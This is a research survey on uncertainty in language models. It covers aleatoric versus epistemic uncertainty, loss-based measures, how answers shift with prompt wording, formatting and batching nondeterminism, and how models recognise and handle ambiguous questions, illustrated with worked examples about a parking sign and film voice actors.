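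Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the driver wants a ruling and a 0.2 probability that the driver wants a translation of the sign. For a ruling, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. For a translation, it gives one answer a probability of 1. The three answers have probabilities of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.097 bits. The chain rule splits this into 0.722 bits from uncertainty about the task and 0.375 bits from uncertainty about the ruling. More knowledge of parking law could reduce only the uncertainty about the ruling.

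Kirchhof and colleagues regard uncertainty about the task as neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. They insist on separating it from lack of knowledge and from equivalent wordings of one answer, because each calls for a different response. In practice, their position is close to that of researchers who give each source its own term. The sum only combines the sources, and separating them again requires the chain rule.

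Context underspecification means that the task is clear but a fact is missing. One example is a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, since the date varies by country. Any number of facts might matter to a conversation, unlike a table of data, which has a limited number of columns that could be empty. Users can usually clarify what they want done, but they may not know the missing fact.

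Kirchhof and colleagues argue that training on more data would not remove either kind, because the user left the information out, although a better model might guess the intended task more often.

### Asking, and explaining what remains

Kirchhof and colleagues propose three directions for research, the first of which is detecting and measuring underspecification. They call the second interactive learning, by analogy with active learning. Active learning improves the model for all future inputs, while interactive learning gathers the information needed for the current request, from a person instead of a database. A system can fail by asking so many questions that the user gives up, by covering every possibility in a long and vague answer, or by silently filling the gap with its own assumption. They suggest estimated mutual information as one way to choose questions, but leave open when a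 system should stop asking. They also want tests with elderly people and young students, who may need more guidance than a programmer who states every requirement.

Their third direction, output uncertainties, concerns what the system tells the user about any remaining doubt. Telling the driver that it is 50 per cent confident would not help much. The system could instead say that the sign forbids parking by day and allows it at night, so the answer depends on the hour. This explanation gives the possibilities, the reason for the doubt and the fact that would settle it. Kirchhof and colleagues want metrics that check whether such explanations cover all the likely answers without adding needless ones. The metrics should also check that the possibilities match the answers the model would actually give, since it could just repeat a list that often appeared in its training data.

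Park and colleagues (2026) make a related appeal in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. They point out that most research still tests single questions and answers, although developers now use agents for highly complex tasks. One of the problems they list is how uncertainty changes during an interaction.

### Starting from the decision

Kirchhof and colleagues set out a research programme but no general measure to replace the old terms. Bickford Smith and colleagues offer one in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They object that researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average entropy of the plausible models, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. They propose starting from a decision and how bad a mistake would be.

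Let z be the unknown fact, p(z) the model's beliefs about it, a an action and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking action a when z is true. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action:

h[p] = min_a E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Different losses lead to different familiar measures of uncertainty. If the action is a single guess at a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for every outcome and the loss is log loss, the best action is to state one's actual beliefs and h is the entropy.

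The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model assigns equal probability to an hour's parking costing 2 or 10 euros, while another assigns equal probability to 2, 3, 4 and 5 euros.

| Beliefs about the fee | Uncertainty under squared loss | Uncertainty under log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 10 euros | 16 | 1 bit |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 euros | 1.25 | 2 bits |

Which model is more uncertain depends on the purpose. The first is more uncertain if large errors matter most, and the second is more uncertain if the aim is to name the exact fee.

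The loss can also come directly from the user's situation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 that parking is forbidden, which is 0.469 bits of entropy. The fine is 100 euros, and using a paid car park unnecessarily wastes 5 euros. The expected loss is 10 euros for parking at the sign and 4.50 euros for driving on to the car park, so the uncertainty is the lower of the two, 4.50 euros. If the fine were 20 euros, parking at the sign would be the better choice and the uncertainty would fall to 2 euros, although the probability would still be 0.1. Asking a question that revealed whether parking is allowed would be worth up to 4.50 euros to the driver in the first case and 2 euros in the second.

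Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in h from new data. This fall depends on the loss, how the model learns and how the data are chosen. The irreducible part is what would remain after unlimited data. Nobody has unlimited data, so they advise focusing on the expected reduction from a realistic amount.

Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the mutual information in the classic formula as an estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, and often a poor one. For the coin of unknown bias, the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty before any tosses. If the coin turns out to land heads 99 per cent of the time, its entropy will fall from 1 bit to 0.08, a reduction of 0.92 bits. If it turns out to be fair, there will be no reduction. The figure of 0.28 is an average over all possible coins, so it can differ greatly from the reduction for the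 actual coin. They suggest that such estimation errors may also explain why aleatoric and epistemic estimates are correlated in experiments.

The obvious difficulty for a chatbot is choosing the loss. The designer of a medical test can work out how much harm a false alarm does, but a general assistant has no information about the size of the driver's fine or how much a detour would matter. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be hard to specify. Using entropy avoids this difficulty by treating all errors alike, but that is also a choice of loss, and perhaps not the one the driver would make.

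### An attempt to unify the measures

Alamri and colleagues share this starting point but add a comparison with reality. They draw imaginary outcomes from the model's own predictions and score the true distribution on them, a quantity they call subjective risk. With q_w for the prediction of a model with weights w, q̄ for the average prediction and p for the true distribution, the expected risk under log loss is

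D(q̄ ‖ p) + E_w D(q_w ‖ q̄) + E_w H(q_w)

The last two terms are the mutual information and the average entropy of the classic formula. The first, called grounding, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The table uses the pairs of models from the start of the report, on the assumption that "yes" is right for 10 per cent of the people who send the question.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Grounding (bits) | Disagreement | Average entropy |
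|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.737 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 2.536 | 0 | 0.469 |

The two models that share a mistake look the most certain by the classic terms, and their error appears in the grounding term. But computing that term requires the true distribution, so a deployed system cannot use it to catch the mistake. The term stays finite under squared loss, but under log loss it becomes infinite whenever a model gives any probability to an answer that is never right. Alamri and colleagues consider this severity an advantage because it penalises invented answers. On a factual question with one right answer, however, a slightly unsure model and a badly wrong one would get the same infinite score.

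Replacing log loss with squared loss turns the entropy formula into the variance-based one that other researchers prefer. For the models that give 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement is then 0.16 and the average variance is 0.09, so disagreement makes up 64 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 53 per cent under log loss. Alamri and colleagues conclude that many disputes over the right measure are really about which loss to use.

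They also object to calling any term reducible without saying what would reduce it, and they consider three resources: more data, a larger model and more computation. More data can increase uncertainty while improving the model. In one experiment, a neural network was overconfident when trained on small datasets. As the researchers added data, its uncertainty rose to the true level and its predictions moved closer to the truth. The account would need a fourth resource, a reply from the user, to cover the driver's missing hour. Alamri and colleagues consider the old words meaningful once a researcher has stated what may change, and they do not ask anyone to abandon them.

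### Where the old terms and plain numbers still help

Kirchhof and colleagues also concede that the two terms quickly convey a method's rough purpose and remain important in training, above all for choosing which examples to label in active learning. Experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues support this use. Choosing training examples by mutual information produced better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information works because it tracks what the model will learn about its parameters from the next few examples. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes much the same case as Kirchhof and colleagues. It explicitly opposes deleting the two words, and asks researchers to define them each time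 and to say what they want to use the estimate for.

Kirchhof and colleagues also consider whether interactive learning needs its own research, since a model could learn to ask questions by imitating recorded conversations. They accept that this works for standardised exchanges, such as a customer-service agent filling in a form, but they worry that a model may repeat a common question after the user has already answered it.

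They accept that numbers are better than explanations when the recipient is another program. A system that abstains when uncertainty is too high can compare a number with a threshold much more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. They still prefer explanations in words for people, partly because some users report trusting an answer blindly once the stated certainty is high enough.

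## How much answers depend on a prompt's wording, format and examples

"Can I park here?" and "Is parking allowed here?" have the same right answer. According to the view that uncertainty has only two kinds, a model that treats these questions differently has a defect. If this view is correct, sensitivity to wording should shrink as models improve. Researchers who give wording its own term expect it to remain a measurable source of uncertainty alongside the others.

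The sensitivity of answers to prompts became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3's results varied drastically with a prompt's phrasing and the order of its examples. Later models need less careful prompting, but their answers can still change with the phrasing or the requested output format.

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the exact tokens it receives, so two texts with the same meaning can give different results. Training on similar requests in many forms encourages consistent results but does not guarantee them. Researchers understand less well why some changes matter more than others.

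### Five ways to change the form of a prompt

Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks in *The Wording Effect*. One language model reworded the problems, a second discarded any rewording that changed the right answer, and a third graded the results by meaning. About 20 rewordings per problem remained. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of the school arithmetic problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording.

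The last figure is based on a very strict standard, since a model with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each of 21 versions would get them all right only 34 per cent of the time. The effects of single changes are easier to interpret. Across all models, adding whitespace made 11.7 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, while turning a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9 per cent. Some changes to long problems went beyond rewording, such as removing content and adding ambiguity. Nobody compared the automatic checks with human judgement.

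Other studies found that paraphrasing had smaller effects or mostly lowered scores. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though this is a tiny sample. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of 34 models, 28 did worse than on the original questions and only one did better. A neutral rewording should help about as often as it hurts, so one possible explanation is that many models had seen the original questions during training.

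Layout, punctuation and spelling affect how text splits into tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a typo splits it into several fragments that the model has rarely seen together. *Brittlebench* measured the effect of such changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, under the worst change in each group.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrase |
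|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding (extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks) badly affected the small Llama model but hardly affected the two commercial ones, whereas typos hurt all four. Reasoning step by step helped little. With the most harmful changes to words, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

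The order of options matters because models tend to choose certain positions or option letters regardless of content. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, shuffled the options in MMLU five times for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation of its accuracy (the typical distance from the mean) was 0.75 per cent of the mean, which is less than half a percentage point for a model with 60 per cent accuracy. The share of individual answers that change may be larger, because answers that become correct offset those that become wrong.

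In-context examples help a model infer the task, so a different choice of examples can suggest a different task or answer format. Their order can also affect the answers, even though it should be irrelevant, because the model processes them as a sequence. *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Lu and colleagues in which the order of examples changed answer quality, though less so in better models. Including examples does not reliably make a model less sensitive to other changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, padding lowered accuracy by up to 27 points when the prompt also contained examples.

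System instructions are text that a developer or provider places before the user's message, often unseen by the user. They frequently include the current date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried every date in 2024 with nine open models, on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. The gap between the best and worst date averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 points on school arithmetic, where the model writes out its steps. They explain that the date can alter an early token, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Adding five examples to the multiple-choice prompts reduced the average gap only to 2.3 points.

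### Right answers marked wrong

Some of the prompt sensitivity in older studies came from how answers were scored. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the option labels as the next token, without having the model write an answer. This can mislead if the template makes the model likely to begin with some other word. Rigid text matching can also wrongly reject an answer, such as "a dozen" when the answer key contains "12".

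*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under label scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model judged them by meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the rule-based marking already recognised equivalent expressions.

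Average accuracy can stay the same across templates even when many individual results change. A model could get 80 of 100 questions right under each of two templates while 40 questions switch between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. Average accuracy hardly changed, but only 73 per cent of the questions got the same mark under every template. That share ranged from 52 per cent on a set of very hard science questions to 88 per cent on short factual ones.

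Language models that act as judges may also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on features such as length and the layout of the criteria, and found none that consistently improved agreement between judges. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and mark the rewordings, the share of problems that a model solved at first but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9 per cent to between 34.0 and 36.2 per cent.

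Judging answers by meaning also doesn't help when a task has no right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on an alien world, using six wordings of the request, and scored the creatures' novelty. Model rankings under the five alternative wordings correlated with the original ranking at 0.66 to 0.97. Each model gave only ten answers per alternative wording, so sampling noise may explain some of the differences in ranking.

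### Running the same prompt again

A study of wording needs a control, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The most obvious cause is randomness in decoding. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and developers can remove the randomness by setting it to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token.

Even then, two runs can differ because rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and fast software chooses the order of its additions based on the shape of the calculation, which can change with the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can swap the top two tokens when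 their scores are nearly equal, and the model then continues from a different text.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt at temperature zero. Qwen3-8B first ran the prompt alone, then in batches. In a batch of eight copies, its output diverged from the solo run at the 58th token, while three other batches matched the solo run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar variation across 12 combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation considerably. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying batching as a main reason the outputs of most online models vary. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can prevent this, though it has drawbacks.

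The parking questions show how to subtract such a baseline. Suppose again that the right answer is "no", and that the model gives it a probability of 0.9 for "Can I park here?" and 0.7 for "Is parking allowed here?" The program samples answers at random.

| Two answers compared | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Both to "Can I park here?" | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Both to "Is parking allowed here?" | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |
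| One to each question | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% |

Two runs of a question with the same wording give different answers 30 per cent of the time on average. Changing the wording between runs raises this to 34 per cent, so the wording adds only 4 percentage points. A study that asked each question once with each wording might attribute the full 34 per cent to the wording. In general, the wording adds (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities under the two wordings. The entropy formula gives a similar result, with the wording accounting for 0.047 of the total 0.722 bits.

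Setting the temperature to zero doesn't show how much a model's probabilities shift between versions of a prompt. If the probability of "no" fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the model would still answer "no" every time, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse its answer. Thakur and colleagues ran each version once at temperature zero, so their figures cannot distinguish large shifts in probability from small ones that were enough to change the answer.

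*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the standard deviation over 30 versions of a prompt and, as a control, over ten repeated runs. Comparison with a control can change a study's conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1 per cent), so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They also re-examined an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases. Some of the answers that changed after paraphrasing might also have changed on a second run of the original text, so the 14.1 per cent does not isolate the effect of wording.

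Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several causes of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| What they varied | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wording of the system instruction (6 versions) | 0.78% |
| Date in the system instruction | 0.78% |
| Order of options (5 versions) | 0.75% |
| Batch size (8 sizes) | 0.61% |
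| Numerical precision (3 formats) | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor (3 types) | 0.48% |

Changing the batch size, which has nothing to do with the request, caused more than three quarters as much variation as rewording the instruction. This suggests that much of the measured sensitivity comes from questions on which the model is almost evenly split, where nearly any disturbance can change the answer. If so, rewording exposes uncertainty that already existed. Near-even splits don't explain all of the sensitivity, however. In a week of tests on GPT-5.1, repeating a day's test gave identical scores, while changing the date shifted accuracy by up to 4 points.

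### The newest models

Repeated runs are also available for models from late 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, six times each. The tasks come in families of four, with an original prompt and three variants that might rename an object, reorder clauses or alter a picture. Researchers can therefore compare repeated runs of one prompt with runs across its family.

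| Model | At least one of four runs right | All four runs right | All four runs right on all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first two columns are almost equal, so repeated runs of a prompt nearly always agree. Its remaining failures are mostly on prompts that it gets wrong every time. For Flash-Lite, the gap between those columns is 31 points, and much of its unreliability appears even when the prompt stays the same. On average across the 18 models, run-to-run variation and consistent failures on a prompt each account for about half of the shortfall in the last column.

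A model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have passed all four in 77.4 per cent of families, close to the actual 80.5 per cent. A model that lacked the underlying skill should have failed several prompts in the same family. However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models did so.

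These results overstate sensitivity to wording. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one failure in earlier models, and the correct answer to a variant may differ from the correct answer to the original. More than half of the prompts also include images, and those prompts were harder. On text-only prompt families, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent by the strictest measure.

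### Adding information instead of rephrasing

Rewording a prompt gives the model no new facts, whereas adding a fact can rule out possible answers. *Prompting the Unknown* describes this difference with an idealised account of how a language model responds. The model first turns the prompt into a prompt concept, which is its understanding of the task and the relevant details. It uses this to derive a response concept, which is the content of the answer, and then puts that content into words. In a request for an email about a meeting, the prompt concept includes the date and room, the response concept is what the email should convey, and the response is the finished text.

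Write X for the prompt, Z_x for the prompt concept, Z_y for the response concept and Y for the response. The uncertainty then has an upper limit:

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z_x | X) + H(Z_y | Z_x) + H(Y | Z_y)

The first term on the right is uncertainty about what the prompt asks for, which is large when the request is underspecified. The second comes from the model's imperfect reasoning. The third contains task variability, such as the result of a coin toss, and semantic redundancy, meaning the many ways to word the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total falls as the prompt carries more task-relevant information. With a perfect model and a complete prompt, only the third term remains.

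Suppose a driver's request about parking leaves open whether it is day or night, both equally likely. The model would answer correctly in either case, using one of two equally likely wordings, so there are four equally likely responses and 2 bits of uncertainty. Stating the time removes 1 bit and leaves only the choice of wording. Rephrasing the request as "Is parking allowed here?" removes no uncertainty, because it could still be day or night. In the idealised model, prompts with the same meaning lead to the same concept, so rewording has no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this idealised model therefore cannot explain why the order of examples matters.

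As with the baker's tastings, a single relevant fact can also raise uncertainty, so the theorem is best read as a statement about averages.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues removed growing amounts of text from 100 multiple-choice questions about medical cases. They deleted whole sentences, particular facts or random tokens, and sampled 100 answers to each version. As they removed more, accuracy fell steadily in every model and the entropy of the answers rose. Decoding randomness affected both the full and the shortened versions, so it cannot easily explain the rise in entropy. Deleting sentences or facts gives better evidence about missing information than deleting random tokens, which also damages the form of the text.

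The amount of information sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. In a comparison of two models that are now old, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did better with the complete case than GPT-4o-mini did with up to 80 per cent of it. But adding irrelevant information could increase uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues call uncertainty from an underspecified prompt epistemic. As long as the model stays fixed, they call all other uncertainty aleatoric, including uncertainty caused by the model's poor quality. If a developer can improve the model, the uncertainty caused by its poor quality becomes epistemic too. Their boundary between the two types therefore depends on what someone can change, much as it does for Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.

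### What the four views predict

On the two-kinds view, sensitivity to form should fade as models improve, and most of the evidence supports this. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models almost always gave the same answer when a yes-or-no question was rephrased, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. Thakur and colleagues dispute the prediction because strong models lost more right answers to rewording than they gained, but a model that starts at 95 per cent has only 5 points to gain. Their own figures for school arithmetic support the prediction. Of the problems Phi-4 solved in the original wording, it also solved 41 per cent in every rewording, compared with 6 per cent for the much weaker Mistral-7B. The decline is uneven, however, since typos still harm the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 about as much as that of smaller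 models.

Wording deserves its own term only if it adds variation beyond that between repeated runs. The tests of GPT-5.1 with different dates suggest that it does. So does *Brittlebench*, which attributes about half of the variance in correctness to the prompt in most open models and more than a quarter in commercial ones, though these shares include some run-to-run noise. Separating out the effect of wording is compatible with the two-kinds view, as is Yang, Hao and colleagues' wording term.

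Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat uncertainty about the template or the examples as reducible, which implies that better choices exist and can be found. The evidence for this is mixed. Harmful rewordings ranked similarly across the eight models Thakur and colleagues tested, so a developer can avoid some of them. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that worked well in general, and a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51 per cent of the time. A developer may therefore have to search again for each model and task. Adding relevant facts helped much more consistently, and every model in the medical tests did better when it had more information about the case.

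Kirchhof and colleagues' proposal to set the labels aside implies that better training will not remove uncertainty caused by information the user left out. The medical tests fit this, since stronger models also lost accuracy when facts were missing from the prompt. The proposal leads to no clear prediction about the size of wording effects.

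## Whether ambiguity belongs to the question or to the model that reads it

The answer to "Can I park here?" can depend on the time of day, which the question leaves out no matter who reads it. Other questions look complete to a reader who knows of only one thing they could refer to. If ambiguity lies in the question, it resembles noise in the data, because every model faces the same amount of it. If it depends on the reader, it is closer to missing knowledge, though a better-informed model may face more of it.

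### How common it is

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) asked annotators to find every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it went on general release. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear event (39 per cent), such as the wedding of a television couple who marry twice, while only 13 per cent of the questions depended on when they were asked.

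The count also depended on the annotators. In the training portion, where one annotator handled each question, the ambiguous share was 47 per cent, and Min and colleagues suspect that annotators working alone missed some answers. Later researchers found that some questions had been wrongly marked as ambiguous. For example, annotators had split "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" into versions for different years, although "latest" has one answer.

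Estimates for requests to chatbots vary even more. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label 3,580 requests from collections used to test language models. It labelled 1.87 per cent as ambiguous, meaning that a word or phrase has several meanings, and 18.27 per cent as missing essential information. Three models all classed the same 1,881 requests, or 53 per cent, as needing more context. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), GPT-4o labelled more than 75 per cent of 500 short questions from real ChatGPT conversations as underspecified.

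The figures differ mainly because they use different definitions. "What is a transformer?" has two meanings, while "Recommend me a good book" has one but leaves out the reader's taste. The last sample also included only questions of 15 to 100 characters, which probably raised its figure. People clearly leave out a lot, but how much can't be expressed as a single percentage.

### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

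Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films has two valid answers available, and a model that has learned about only one has a single answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues, in *What Is a Clarification?*, use this example to separate two quantities. World ambiguity is the number of valid answers that the question allows. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. With p for the true distribution of answers and q for the model's distribution, the two sets are

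W(x) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

M(x) = {y in W(x) : q(y | x) > 0}

A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the second condition requires a probability large enough to matter. Wrong answers never count, so M(x) can be smaller than W(x) but never larger.

World ambiguity depends on facts about the world as well as the wording of the question. For example, the same question about the snake had one fewer answer before 2016. Min and colleagues likewise describe ambiguity as a function of both the question and the evidence. That evidence is the same for every model, but M(x) differs between models.

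Counting answers also leaves out how likely each one is. If 99 per cent of people who ask about the snake mean the newer film, the true distribution has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. World ambiguity is two in both cases, but asking the user to clarify would be much more worthwhile with the even split.

Because of the gap between the two sets, a less informed model can get a lower uncertainty score than a better informed one. Suppose the askers split evenly between the films. A model that has learned both cast lists might give each name a probability of 0.5, which is 1 bit of entropy. A model that has learned little about the older film might give Johansson 0.9 and Holloway 0.1, which is 0.469 bits. By the identity for expected loss, both models face 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, but the less informed one also has 0.74 bits of epistemic uncertainty,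 which its entropy does not measure.

### Three conditions on a clarification

Researchers had used clarifications for years without defining them exactly. Tang and colleagues propose three conditions:

1. Uniqueness: the clarified question has exactly one answer. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" passes.
2. Faithfulness: that answer is also a valid answer to the original question. A question about who voiced Mowgli in 1967 has one answer, but it fails here.
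3. Answer equivalence: two clarifications count as the same if they lead to the same answer, however their wording differs.

From these conditions they prove a one-to-one match between valid answers and groups of equivalent clarifications. The first two conditions ensure that each group leads to one valid answer. Two separate groups cannot lead to the same answer, because the third condition would have merged them. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, then every answer has a group. One can therefore count the distinguishable readings of a question by counting its valid answers.

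The definition is convenient but departs from the ordinary idea of a reading. If a sign has the same rules for cars and vans, "I drive a car" and "I drive a van" fall into one group. More oddly, "Who played Black Widow in the 2012 film *The Avengers*?" meets all three conditions as a clarification of the snake question, because its only answer is Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning, but say this does not happen in practice because their method writes each clarification from the original question.

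### The CircleClar procedure

The match between answers and clarifications suggests a test. If a model's answer belongs to a real reading, the model should be able to state that reading and then arrive at the same answer again. CircleClar carries out this test without access to the model's weights or probabilities:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, six times over.
2. Another model merges answers with the same meaning into one set of candidates.
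3. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question to which that candidate would be the only answer.
4. In a fresh prompt, the model answers the clarified question ten times.
5. The program keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears in at least six of the ten replies.

Tang and colleagues built a reference set of the answers each model could give. They asked the model each of the clarified questions supplied with the datasets ten times, and counted an answer as available if the model gave it at least nine times, or at least eight for database requests. They compared CircleClar's set with this reference set using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra answers.

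They tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, on 100 questions with carefully corrected annotations, and on 96 requests from AMBROSIA, which the model must answer with an SQL database query. Two queries counted as the same answer if they returned the same information. The table gives the average F1 for the two stronger models on the two smaller sets.

| Method | Corrected questions, GPT-5.4-mini | Corrected questions, GPT-5.5 | Database requests, GPT-5.4-mini | Database requests, GPT-5.5 |
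|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' method, adapted | 63.9 | 77.9 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| 50 sampled answers | 55.5 | 61.8 | 36.1 | 45.5 |
| One list of answers | 59.4 | 68.5 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 48.6 |

CircleClar had the best F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but with GPT-5.5, the strongest model, another method beat it on all three datasets. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the adapted method's threshold to maximise its F1 on each dataset. Larger models also listed fewer invalid answers to begin with, so the circular check had fewer to catch. For these models, just asking for a list came close to the full procedure on the corrected questions and did better on the database requests.

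Model ambiguity grew with capability. On AmbigQA, larger models could give more of the valid answers on average, and the number they could give tracked the true number more closely, though even the strongest model remained well below the true average. A stronger model therefore has more reasons to ask what the user meant, although it is also better informed when it guesses.

Tang and colleagues base a rule on this count. A model should abstain if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has two or more. In most tests, CircleClar followed this rule better than models instructed to follow it. But the rule is debatable. Under it, a model with information on only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", and the evaluation counts this as correct even if the user meant the cartoon. A model should also abstain if it can identify both films but has no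 cast information for either, although it could ask which film the user means and then look up the answer. Tang and colleagues list readings that a model recognises but cannot answer as a limitation.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes questions whose ambiguity is visible on the surface from those whose ambiguity depends on knowledge. Any competent reader can notice the missing contest in "Who won?" or the driver's missing hour, but only someone who has heard of both films can see that the snake question is ambiguous. This division seems better than attributing all ambiguity to the question or all of it to the model.

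### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Early chatbots were poor at recognising ambiguity even when asked to look for it. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) built about 12,000 examples and tested five models on 3,600 of them. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, did best, telling ambiguous requests from clear ones with an average accuracy of 54.25 per cent. The smaller models tended to call nearly everything ambiguous. CLAMBER's categories already mixed properties of the request with properties of the model reading it. It classed a missing date or place as "aleatoric output", and a product name that the model had not encountered as "epistemic misalignment".

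Later models recognised more ambiguity but seldom acted on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, they almost always gave one, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer.

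The gap is real but probably smaller than measured. Many of the models also flagged a large share of clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to say "ambiguous" when the prompt raised the possibility. In the other condition, the prompt told them to answer directly, which discourages asking questions. Su and Cardie attribute the behaviour to training that rewards answers that look helpful, but they did not test this explanation.

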